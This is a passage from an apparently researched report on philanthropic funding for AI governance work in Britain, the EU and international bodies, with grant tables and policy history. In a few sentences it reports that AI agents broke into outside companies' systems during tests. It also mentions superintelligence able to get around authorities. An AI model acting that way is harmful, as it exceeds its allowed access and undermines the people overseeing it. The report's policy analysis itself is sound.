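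GovAI's advisory board has also had ties to Open Philanthropy. Its first members included Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy. She has since left the board, but two of its five current members, Ord and Helen Toner, work at institutes that the funder has also supported. They may be excellent at the job, and a small field has few experienced people to choose from, but they have some reason to avoid a public quarrel with the foundation that funds both GovAI and their own institutes.

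GovAI's rules deal mainly with a different danger. Staff with a strong conflict of interest must withdraw from a decision, and GovAI does not currently accept donations from for-profit organisations. It also promises to refuse any gift it believes might compromise its independence. The reader who raised the question about DeepMind in 2021 pointed out that this last promise relies on the judgement of people who would find the money very tempting. He was thinking of companies, but his point also applies to a foundation that covers half of GovAI's budget. Refusing corporate money protects research on AI companies but leaves GovAI more reliant on the few philanthropists who care about the subject.

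In its favour, Open Philanthropy mostly gave GovAI general support and left the choice of subjects to its researchers. They have used it to write about data centres, legal work, public opinion and export policy, which a funder interested only in catastrophe would be unlikely to have commissioned. Their work is also more politically varied than one might expect. In 2025 a GovAI researcher published a paper on the labour market with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, although a reader replying to Muehlhauser on the EA Forum, under *lukeprog's quick takes*, suspected that Good Ventures would not pay for right-of-centre policy work in the United States. Few donors wanted to pay for AI governance research in 2020, so without Open Philanthropy the field would probably have been smaller and might have relied more on AI companies.

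This reply is convincing about the range of subjects, but weaker on whether GovAI's researchers would publish something the funder disliked, such as a paper arguing that the funder's approach to AI policy does harm. Longer grants would make it easier to publish such work. Of the $9.7 million in published grants from October 2024 to June 2025, only $1 million had a stated term of more than one year, and GovAI received new money every few months. More donors would also help, unless they all took their advice from Coefficient Giving.

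## British think tanks, fellowships and the UK government

GovAI mainly does research and trains people. Open Philanthropy also supported two British think tanks that take proposals on AI to ministers and officials, and several programmes that bring students and researchers into the field. The table lists the published grants.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), Cambridge | January 2023 | £661,720 | Student fellowship on existential risks |
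| ERA | April 2024 | £809,000 | Summer fellowship on risks from AI |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | August 2024 | £4,000,000 over three years, plus up to £3,000,000 in matching money | General support |
| Tony Blair Institute | November 2024 | $636,000 over two years | AI governance papers, roundtables and briefings |
| Pivotal Research | Undated | £686,000 | Student research fellowships |
| London Initiative for Safe AI | March 2025 | £1,268,000 | General support |
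| ERA | 2025 | £1,876,458 | Two fellowships and a conference |

Excluding the matching money, these grants total about £9.8 million. The think tanks received £4.5 million, and the fellowships and the London Initiative received £5.3 million. The true total is higher, because Open Philanthropy also supported an earlier version of the ERA fellowship in March 2022, as well as BlueDot Impact and Arcadia Impact, two other British training organisations. The 2024 figure for ERA is uncertain, because Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risk Alliance Cambridge AI Fellowship* gave it as £809,000, or $832,814, but £809,000 was worth about $1 million that spring.

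### Two think tanks and a promised law

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) advises governments on extreme risks from AI and biology. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* describes a grant of £4 million over three years, plus a further pound for every pound CLTR raises from other donors, up to £3 million. If CLTR claimed all the matching money, Open Philanthropy would provide £7 million of the £10 million total. The match gives CLTR a reason to look for other donors, but it would still depend heavily on Open Philanthropy. The grant is general support and covers biosecurity as well as AI, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it pays for AI policy.

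CLTR existed for years before this grant. It had raised more than $2.8 million by June 2022, mostly from other donors, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. The Future of Life Institute's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)* lists another recommendation, of $769,000 for general support.

The Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former Labour prime minister, received a grant for a project led by Jakob Mökander. His team planned to publish papers on AI governance, host roundtables and prepare policy briefings, according to Good Ventures' *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change*. The grant was for two years, so it was due to run out around November 2026.

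Both grants came soon after Labour won the July 2024 election and promised a law on the most powerful AI models. Think tanks with good ideas about such a law had an unusually good chance of being heard. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *New grant announcement and match fund now live* (2024) described a "crucial window of opportunity" in AI and biosecurity. It is unclear whether the funder timed the grants for the bill, which the government later postponed.

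Open Philanthropy has made no known grant to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute that has criticised the government's plans for AI as too weak. This is unsurprising, because much of the institute's work concerns the effects of AI systems already in use, while Open Philanthropy prioritises catastrophic risks.

### The fellowships

ERA's programme has grown and become more focused on AI. The 2023 grant, described in Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance*, paid for students to research existential risks in general, and the funder classed it as support for the effective altruism community. By 2024 the fellowship was about risks from advanced AI. The 2025 grant, described in Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025*, was almost three times as large as the 2023 grant and added a conference on technical AI governance.

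ERA fellows spend ten weeks in Cambridge on their own research projects, guided by experts. ERA pays for their housing, meals, flights and visas and gives them a stipend, according to *Fully Funded ERA Summer Fellowship 2026 in Cambridge UK*, a promotional listing. Full funding helps a programme attract applicants from poorer families or from outside Europe. Pivotal's fellowships also consist mainly of supervised research. Open Philanthropy said they offer guidance to undergraduates and graduate students working on global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI.

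The London Initiative for Safe AI is a charity and research centre that provides shared infrastructure for London's AI safety community. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* lists AI governance among the charity's purposes, along with education and technical safety, so only part of its £1,268,000 in funding counts as policy money.

The grant descriptions for ERA and Pivotal contain no selection criteria and no figures on what fellows did afterwards. Without alumni figures like GovAI's, outsiders cannot judge whether ERA's larger grants have produced more people who work on AI policy.

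### How the Bletchley summit came about

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper on AI that emphasised investment and skilled jobs. It discussed mostly familiar dangers, such as invasions of privacy and accidents with self-driving vehicles. In late May, Sunak and his technology secretary, Chloe Smith, met the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss safety, according to Punching Up's *The AI White Paper Explained* (2023). Within days, hundreds of scientists and technology executives signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

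In June, Sunak announced an international summit while policymakers were still alarmed by the statement, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that by October he was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". The summit took place at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, at the start of November.

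The government had meanwhile set up a taskforce on advanced AI under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. It turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025.

Seven weeks before the summit, Laurie Clarke's Politico article *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans* (14 September 2023) gave a less flattering explanation for the change of policy. It linked the change to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members often rank AI catastrophe among the most important problems. Open Philanthropy has long been the movement's largest funder. spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) was harsher. It concluded that the "weirdos have captured Westminster" and argued that money from Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted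 cryptocurrency entrepreneur, had made fringe beliefs respectable.

The grant record supports the weaker claim that Open Philanthropy helped pay for many of the experts and some of the public argument that Sunak could draw on when he became interested. It had recommended about $6 million to GovAI by May 2023, and several people from GovAI, including Jade Leung, went on to work at AISI. CLTR is also credited on the EA Forum with placing people in government. The Center for AI Safety, the American group that organised the statement on extinction, was another of Open Philanthropy's grantees.

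The dates make it less likely that grants to British think tanks produced the summit. The large grant to CLTR came nine months after Bletchley, and the one to the Tony Blair Institute came a year after. Sunak also heard about the dangers directly from the heads of three AI companies, who could meet him without a foundation's help. None of these records shows who persuaded him, or whether he would have held a summit without the people Open Philanthropy had supported.

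Defenders of the policy can also point out that it outlasted Sunak's time as prime minister. Three years later a Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, used similar language about losing control of AI. He had better evidence than Sunak, because by then AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems during tests. This is a good reply to the charge that the worry was a fringe belief, but a weaker one to the charge that a small group of donors had too much say in 2023, because a lobby can have too much power even if it is right.

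### What public money changed

Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) write in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that early in 2026 AISI was the only organisation outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. They call AISI the anchor of Britain's influence on AI governance. Cavanaugh was a summer fellow at GovAI when he wrote this, so the praise comes partly from inside the network that Open Philanthropy paid to build.

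HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a large package of AI spending in October 2026. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the trade association techUK, counts more than £415 million in the package for AI security, including another £120 million for AISI. That £120 million is about 12 times the total of the grants in the table. The package also includes £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, which overlaps with the other half of CLTR's work.

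AISI also makes grants. Its Challenge Fund offers universities and nonprofits in any country £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, and an earlier programme chose 20 projects on risks to systems such as financial markets and power grids. CLTR's £4 million grant equals 20 Challenge Fund grants of the maximum size. CLTR's grant is general support, whereas AISI usually pays monthly in arrears, once a project has reported on its milestones. A small think tank with no savings would struggle to pay salaries while it waited for AISI's money.

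Philanthropy is therefore needed less for technical testing and relatively more for work that a government is unlikely to pay for. A think tank that wants to argue that AISI is too close to the AI companies would be unwise to depend on AISI for income. That argument is worth considering, because AISI needs the companies' consent to test their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic are also giving the new biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in credits and access.

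AISI's access depends on the American government as well. For a time the Trump administration blocked testing organisations outside the United States from seeing such models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that AISI resumed its work in October 2026, on models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Neither public nor private British funding could have ended that interruption. A British law requiring tests might have given companies a legal reason to cooperate, though it could also have started a dispute with the American government.

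### The frontier AI bill that never came

Labour's promise appeared in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's planned laws. Ministers said they would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. They first planned a narrow bill that would have required companies to submit their models to AISI for testing. According to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, the government delayed the bill in June 2025 to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would instead introduce a comprehensive bill in the next parliamentary session, with provisions on copyright.

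Adding copyright brought in an angry dispute between AI companies and the creative industries that had little to do with testing models. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026) complained that there was still no bill and no consultation by March 2026. Voters were not the obstacle, since 88% of respondents to a survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes wanted the government to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed serious risks.

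The pressure rose again in the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside companies' systems. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said binding rules could follow if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and announced possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including a duty to report serious AI incidents. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that he had offered no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She added that the reporting duty might fall only on the victims of an incident, such as hospitals and power companies.

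Burnham's statements on AI went further than his legislation. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI, and announced a cabinet committee on the subject, which he will chair. He also wants other countries to agree safeguards during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. In a letter published at his request, AISI warned that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them, though it was "highly uncertain" about the speed of progress, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the government asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The only law it promises there is the cyber bill, which tightens security rules for essential services and data centres. At the start of December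 2026, there was still no government bill on frontier AI.

Alex Sobel, a backbench Labour MP, introduced a bill on 8 September that would ban the development and use of artificial superintelligence. He used a procedure that lets an MP make a short case for a new law. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage Britain's security because it can disable or get around the authorities. It would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to such a system. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the bill alongside a similar effort in the United States.

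More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the bill and seek an international agreement. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government refused to back the bill. Parliament scheduled the next debate for 13 November, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and this one is unlikely to get much further without the government's support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

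ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, published the lawmakers' letter and, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), drafted Sobel's bill. It has no known grant from Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving. The funder's published grants to British think tanks pay for research, briefings and general support, and none is described as funding a campaign for a frontier AI law. CLTR could use its general support to argue for such a law within the limits of the grant agreement and American tax law. The narrow bill of 2024 would have suited the funder's preference for rules aimed at the worst risks, and the funder's grantees had the expertise to advise on the details. Since the government shelved that bill, they have had no government text to work on.

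## Brussels groups and the EU AI Act

The EU has had a law on frontier AI since August 2024, while Britain has none. The AI Act took more than three years to pass, and officials, engineers and companies are still working out what parts of it require in practice. Outside groups had several chances to influence it. Most of Open Philanthropy's known funding for this work came after the biggest political fight, over general-purpose models, ended in December 2023.

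### How an outside group could influence the Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It would ban a few uses and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. It set no specific duties for general-purpose models, as ChatGPT would not be released for another 19 months. Outside groups could comment in a public consultation or talk to the officials who had written the text.

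The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament then each prepared amendments. The Council's version of December 2022 covered general-purpose AI but left most of the details for later. In June 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous, Parliament voted for a version that put duties directly on the developers of the underlying models. A nonprofit could suggest wording to a member of Parliament or a national ministry. The ministries are in 27 capitals, so a group with staff only in Brussels could easily miss an early objection in Paris or Berlin.

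Negotiators from the Commission, Council and Parliament settled their differences in private talks called trilogues. Outsiders could not take part, but they could brief a negotiator they already knew or try to change a government's position through the press.

The final law left much of the detail to a Code of Practice for general-purpose models and to technical standards for high-risk systems. Independent experts led the drafting of the code, with close to 1,000 participants, so a nonprofit could comment on drafts or put forward a staff member to lead part of the work. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards, and a company that follows an officially accepted standard is presumed to comply with the law. Experts usually join the committee through their national standards body and may attend meetings for years. A charity needs a donor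 to pay an expert's salary for that long, whereas a large company can lend one of its engineers.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Outside groups can send it evidence about a company, and people they have trained can apply to work there.

### The grants that reached Brussels

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for Good | Uncertain (two grants) | $461,069 | EU Tech Policy Fellowship and operating costs |
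| Talos Network | July 2024 | $662,378 | General support |
| Talos Network | After July 2024 (two grants) | $1,493,840 | General support |
| AI Standards Lab | Undated | $200,000 | AI standards and risk management frameworks |

These grants total about $2.8 million, roughly as much as a single grant to GovAI in June 2025. More than 90% of the money went to one fellowship under two names. Training for Good, founded in 2021, ran it as the EU Tech Policy Fellowship and then split into two organisations, as Conrad explained in *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*. One of them, the Talos Network, kept the fellowship.

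The dates are incomplete. Open Philanthropy's *Training for Good Operating Costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship* says the two early grants paid for two cohorts of fellows. Good Ventures' *Training for Good* dates the award to January 2025, but the two successor organisations already had separate budgets in 2024, so Open Philanthropy probably made the decision earlier. If so, some of this money may have paid for fellows who were in Brussels while the Act was still under negotiation. Open Philanthropy's *Talos Network General Support* records the first grant under the new name, and Good Ventures lists two later ones.

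The grant to the AI Standards Lab was probably made around the end of 2024, since Open Philanthropy listed it near GovAI's three-year grant of November 2024. The grant's description does not mention the EU or JTC 21, so some of the $200,000 may have paid for work on other standards. Two grants to the Effective Altruism Foundation for research and advocacy on European policy don't belong in the total. One, for $697,268, concerned development aid, according to Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Foundation*. Open Philanthropy described the other, for $200,000, as support for biosecurity.

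Four other groups that have worked on European AI policy have no known direct grant from Open Philanthropy. They are The Future Society, a nonprofit that advises governments on AI; SaferAI, a French group that studies how companies manage risk; Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank; and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels. Open Philanthropy may have made grants to them that it did not publish.

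Open Philanthropy has probably helped all four indirectly. Talos Network pays for its best fellows to spend six months at a host organisation, and its *Support Talos AI Policy Placements* lists all four as hosts. A junior placement costs about €20,000. Most of Talos's budget has historically come from grants Open Philanthropy recommended, so Good Ventures may be covering most of the cost of these placements. The hosts also include the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose priorities differ considerably from Open Philanthropy's.

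The direct grants were small compared with CFG's spending. Centre for Future Generations' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists spending of €7.28 million in 2025, almost three times the total in the table. The money also paid for work on biotechnology, brain-computer devices and climate. CFG had the equivalent of 35 full-time staff that year. It says its seed funding came from two philanthropic foundations, which it does not name in its financial summary. It drew €1.7 million of its 2025 spending from reserves, so it is now looking for more donors.

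### What the fellowship buys

The Talos Fellowship starts with eight weeks of reading and guest speakers, followed by a week in Brussels where fellows meet officials, think-tank directors and company policy staff. About 50 people take part each year. The original version was open only to EU citizens, and *Announcing the EU Tech Policy Fellowship* directed readers to the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship if they wanted an American equivalent. Open Philanthropy supported the European programme but did not start it.

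Talos reports that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, or 70%, moved into work on advanced AI policy or safety. Some went to the European Commission, the UK's AI Security Institute or the Centre for European Policy Studies, a large Brussels think tank. Talos also cites a survey by the careers charity 80,000 Hours in which organisations ranked Talos as the second-best source of AI policy recruits.

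One reader of Talos's fundraising appeal asked whether its fellows reduce the risk more than the people employers would otherwise have hired. Neither the 70% figure nor the survey measures this. The AI Office would have filled its posts without Talos, possibly with lawyers who knew more about EU procedure and less about language models. But a free researcher for six months may let a think tank with little money do work it would otherwise have dropped.

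### The fight over general-purpose models

In November 2023, with the trilogues almost finished, France, Germany and Italy put the whole Act at risk by objecting to binding rules for general-purpose models. They preferred codes of conduct that developers would write for themselves. Two start-ups that build such models, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against the rules.

Trevor Levin, whose work on Open Philanthropy's AI governance team included the EU, described the outcome in an online post soon after negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. As he understood it, people worried about catastrophic risk had wanted the Act to cover every sufficiently capable general-purpose model. They wanted at least the most important safety rules to apply to open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Ideally, they also wanted extra restrictions on models trained with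 more than a certain amount of computing power, as some negotiators had suggested in October. Most of all, they hoped the new AI Office would be free to require tests for dangerous capabilities and protection against theft.

They got most of this. Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models must document how their models work, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork, but not from the duties for systemic risk.

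Penalties were weaker than Levin's post suggested. He gave the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's global revenue, whichever is higher. In the final text, that maximum applies to uses of AI that the Act bans, while developers of general-purpose models face at most €15 million or 3%.

The deal did not settle what a developer would have to do to comply, and nobody had yet specified which tests were good enough or how much risk was acceptable. Levin guessed that JTC 21 and similar bodies would write the codes setting these requirements, though the Commission later set up a separate process for the Code of Practice. He thought the Act might make developers much more careful, but that it might also end up too vague, captured by industry, "bogged down in legal challenges", or so burdensome that AI companies left the European market.

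It is hard to say how much philanthropy helped the rules survive. Levin credited policy research with identifying the solutions and also mentioned work in Brussels, but he did not name a paper or a grantee. Research can explain why negotiators had a workable idea, such as a computing threshold, when they needed a compromise, but it explains less well why three large governments gave way within a month.

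A public campaign may have helped there by making it easier for members of Parliament to hold firm. Well-known figures such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, argued for keeping the rules. Supporters published open letters and opinion articles, and some accused the companies' lobbyists of lying. But France, Germany and Italy were already in a weak political position. Parliament had voted for duties on developers in June and could block any deal that left them out. Spain, which chaired the Council's side of the talks until the end of December, wanted to finish the law during its term. Parliament's veto power was probably the main reason the rules survived, and it would have existed without either the campaign or the research.

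### Did the funder neglect advocacy?

A commenter on Levin's post argued that many people who wanted to help might achieve more through advocacy than through another research project. The commenter pointed out that lobbying by two companies had changed the positions of France and Germany, and that public pressure had pushed in the other direction. The commenter also thought that Open Philanthropy, Levin's employer, was too wary of campaigns and lobbying, and that its money and its influence on the field's culture had led others to do too much research. The commenter admitted to having no compelling evidence for this, and noted that Levin had joined too recently to be responsible.

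Levin agreed that advocacy was important and that ambitious campaigns were neglected. He found it "far from clear" that people should have put less effort into research or work in Brussels to make room for them. He wrote that Open Philanthropy's strategy was "pretty bullish" on advocacy, but that the organisation had taken a while to find staff who could learn about the opportunities and begin to fund them.

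The commenter found this too vague and asked which campaigns the funder had supported, which it had rejected and what it thought of groups such as the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and The Future Society. Without answers, people could see only that Open Philanthropy didn't seem to fund some of the best-known campaigns. Levin replied in a personal capacity that an increasingly hostile political climate limited how open the funder could be without harming its partners. He also said he liked some campaigns that he didn't think Open Philanthropy should fund, partly because it was sometimes the wrong donor.

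There is good evidence that Open Philanthropy was short of staff who knew the EU. Levin handled the EU alongside other jurisdictions and said he was no expert on its politics. A reader corrected his comparison of EU institutions with American ones, which he called a "classic American mistake". However, Open Philanthropy decides how many people to hire and what they work on. It had been making AI governance grants for years when the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it could have hired a specialist then.

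The known grants made since Levin and his colleagues learned the field went to training and standards, and none is described as paying for a public campaign on the Act. This fits Levin's post, in which he encouraged readers to consider jobs at standards bodies and EU offices. If a lack of staff had been the only obstacle, grants for European campaigns should have appeared in that time. The critic's view therefore fits Europe better than Levin's reply does, though unpublished grants could change this.

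Similar complaints came later from the United States. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, published after the Washington advocacy group Center for AI Policy closed, blamed funders for setting too high a standard for advocacy and favouring research, but admitted that the group had made hiring mistakes. A group that failed to raise enough money has an obvious reason to blame donors, so this is weaker evidence than the pattern of European grants.

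Open Philanthropy also had a reasonable motive for not campaigning in Europe. If an American billionaire had funded a campaign against a French and a German start-up, it could have helped the start-ups argue that the rules threatened European independence. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) similarly says that groups working on European policy benefit from donors who are identifiably European. These concerns are a reason to help European donors pay for campaigns, but they don't show that research was the better use of money in 2023.

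### The Code of Practice and the delayed standards

Work on the Code of Practice ran from September 2024 to July 2025. Open Philanthropy's clearest connection to it is through GovAI, whose policy director, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair. SaferAI staff also worked on the Code, including Francesca Sheeka, who later joined Talos.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which has a large Open Philanthropy grant, also contributed a report. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with what leading AI companies had already promised or were already doing. Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, co-wrote it. If a developer says that a proposed measure is impractical, an official can use such a comparison to point to a competitor that already follows it. Such a comparison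 can also make the rules less ambitious, because drafters may hesitate to ask for something that no company does yet.

The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that has not signed must still obey the Act and show the AI Office by other means that it complies. Mistral signed even though it had lobbied against binding rules less than two years earlier.

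JTC 21 moved more slowly. Companies complained that they could not prepare for the high-risk rules without finished standards, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The AI part of the package came into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported that month. It delayed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, and banned using AI to make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child abuse.

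The delay matters less to a funder concerned with catastrophe than to groups that work on hiring software or credit scoring, because it left the duties for general-purpose models in place. But it gives the AI Standards Lab and other nonprofits more time to influence the standards, if they can afford to keep attending meetings.

### Who is paid to work on enforcement

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, though models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents from a developer, test a model itself, order the developer to fix a problem or withdraw the model, and impose fines. The AI Office therefore needs people who can read a company's safety report and judge whether the tests were any good.

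Talos has supplied some of these people, and its alumni already work in the AI Office. Open Philanthropy has substantially supported Talos, GovAI and the Oxford initiative, but none of the grants was specifically for monitoring how the AI Office uses its new powers. CFG monitors this in its Enforcement Tracker, which also covers the EU's data protection and digital market laws.

Some of the outside groups that press the AI Office have other donors. The European AI & Society Fund's *Grantee Database* lists a January 2026 grant of €80,000 over two years to the Ada Lovelace Institute to work with the Office and study the Omnibus, and €118,800 to the consumer group ANEC to work on standards. The fund's *Strategic actions for philanthropy and civil society on the enforcement* describes a report it commissioned on where civil society could act.

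Talos would like to place more fellows inside governments and EU institutions, where they could help apply the law directly, but its dependence on one American funder makes this difficult. Some institutions have rules against taking staff funded this way, and others are uneasy about how it would look. Talos says the evidence for this is still early, but thinks it is probably the biggest obstacle to new kinds of placement.

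Other money has been hard to find. Talos began 2025 still needing to raise most of its budget of about $2.9 million, and Conrad's appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund raised nothing. For 2026 it budgeted €2.5 million and expected earlier donors to cover about 80%. It hoped to raise €200,000 of the rest from new donors for placements in European government institutions, enough for ten junior fellows. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced a $129,000 grant (*Talos Network*, 2026). The grant makes Talos a little less dependent on Coefficient Giving but does not add a European donor, because the institute is also American.

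## International institutions and coordination between states

The European Commission can fine an AI developer, but no body with worldwide membership can. International bodies can still help governments by establishing what scientists know about AI, setting common standards, checking whether states or companies keep their promises, and bringing governments together to talk. Open Philanthropy paid for research and advice on how such bodies should work, mainly at a Geneva think tank and at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute.

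### What international bodies can do

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI tries to build scientific consensus. Its 40 members serve until February 2029 and publish a report every year, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington office. The panel has no power over governments or companies. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies in its first report. They thought recommendations would politicise the evidence, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues explained in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The report did give governments some basic facts to work from, such as that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%.

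The OECD works on standards. It collects reports from AI companies on how they follow the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. It cannot penalise a company that reports badly or refuses to report. The OECD updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but the G7 leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted in June. The OECD's head, Mathias Cormann, has also described a common system for reporting AI incidents that could grow into an international response centre, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

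Nobody verifies compliance with international rules on AI. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its board can report a state to the UN Security Council, but inspectors need the state's cooperation, which Iran suspended in July 2025 after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. An inspectorate for AI would also need states' cooperation, as well as reliable ways to measure what a company had done with its computers. The technical programme that Open Philanthropy supports at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative could help to develop these measurements.

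The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all 193 member states. Representatives of more than 170 countries attended the first session in Geneva in July 2026, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The Dialogue cannot make binding rules, and the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

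### The grants

The table lists the published grants for work on international governance and on national governments outside the UK and the EU. One of the grants also covers the EU.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Endowment | March 2022 | $597,717 over two years | Research on international AI governance |
| Carnegie Endowment | April 2025 | $443,732 over two years | Research on international AI governance |
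| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | Undated | $1,461,194 over two years | General support |
| Good Ancestors | Undated (two grants) | $582,000 over two years | Policy advocacy in Australia |
| Gradient Institute | 2024 | $20,000 | Australian AI Safety Forum |
| Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales | Undated | $110,000 | AI policy research and science diplomacy in the EU and Latin America |
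| Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales | Undated | $212,510 over two years | Website on AI risks for policymakers |

These grants total about $3.4 million. The Simon Institute and Carnegie together received $2.5 million of that, the same amount GovAI received in a single grant in October 2024.

Both Carnegie grants funded a project led by Matt Sheehan, who is best known for his work on Chinese AI policy. Open Philanthropy described the 2022 grant as support for research on international AI governance. The 2025 grant came through the open call for proposals. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2025) says the research also covers the companies building the most advanced systems.

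Open Philanthropy's other known links to official processes are less direct. GovAI ran an expert survey with the OECD and has lent it staff. The Oxford Martin initiative's memo *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco and Trager, 2025), to which a GovAI researcher contributed, discusses how the summits that began at Bletchley should continue. Open Philanthropy also recommended $2 million over two years for AI safety research at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded.

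Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned at the Bletchley summit to review the evidence on the most capable AI systems. The stated purpose of the Mila grant is the institute's own research, so the grant should not count as support for the report.

### The Simon Institute and the UN negotiations

The Simon Institute began work in Geneva in 2021 to help the UN and similar bodies reduce global catastrophic risks. By July 2022 it had received $820,000 from the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by Sam Bankman-Fried, and more than $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. The Future Fund collapsed with Bankman-Fried's companies that November. In 2023 the institute narrowed its work to AI.

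Open Philanthropy's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance General Support* gives no date for the grant, so it is unclear how much of the money arrived while states were still negotiating the panel and the Dialogue. Because the grant was for general support, the institute could use it to respond to each new draft as it appeared.

The Simon Institute's first contribution concerned the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on technology that UN member states adopted in September 2024. In early 2023 the institute held workshops, read other organisations' submissions, and wrote a proposal to complement them. *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models* called for international coordination of AI audits, shared reporting of incidents, compatible safety standards, and training for experts from poorer countries, but not for a scientific panel.

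*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) cited several recent proposals for an international body to build expert consensus, and suggested a Commission on Frontier AI modelled partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The UN secretary-general set up an AI Advisory Body the same year. The Advisory Body recommended a scientific panel and a global dialogue, according to The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025), and states included both in the Global Digital Compact.

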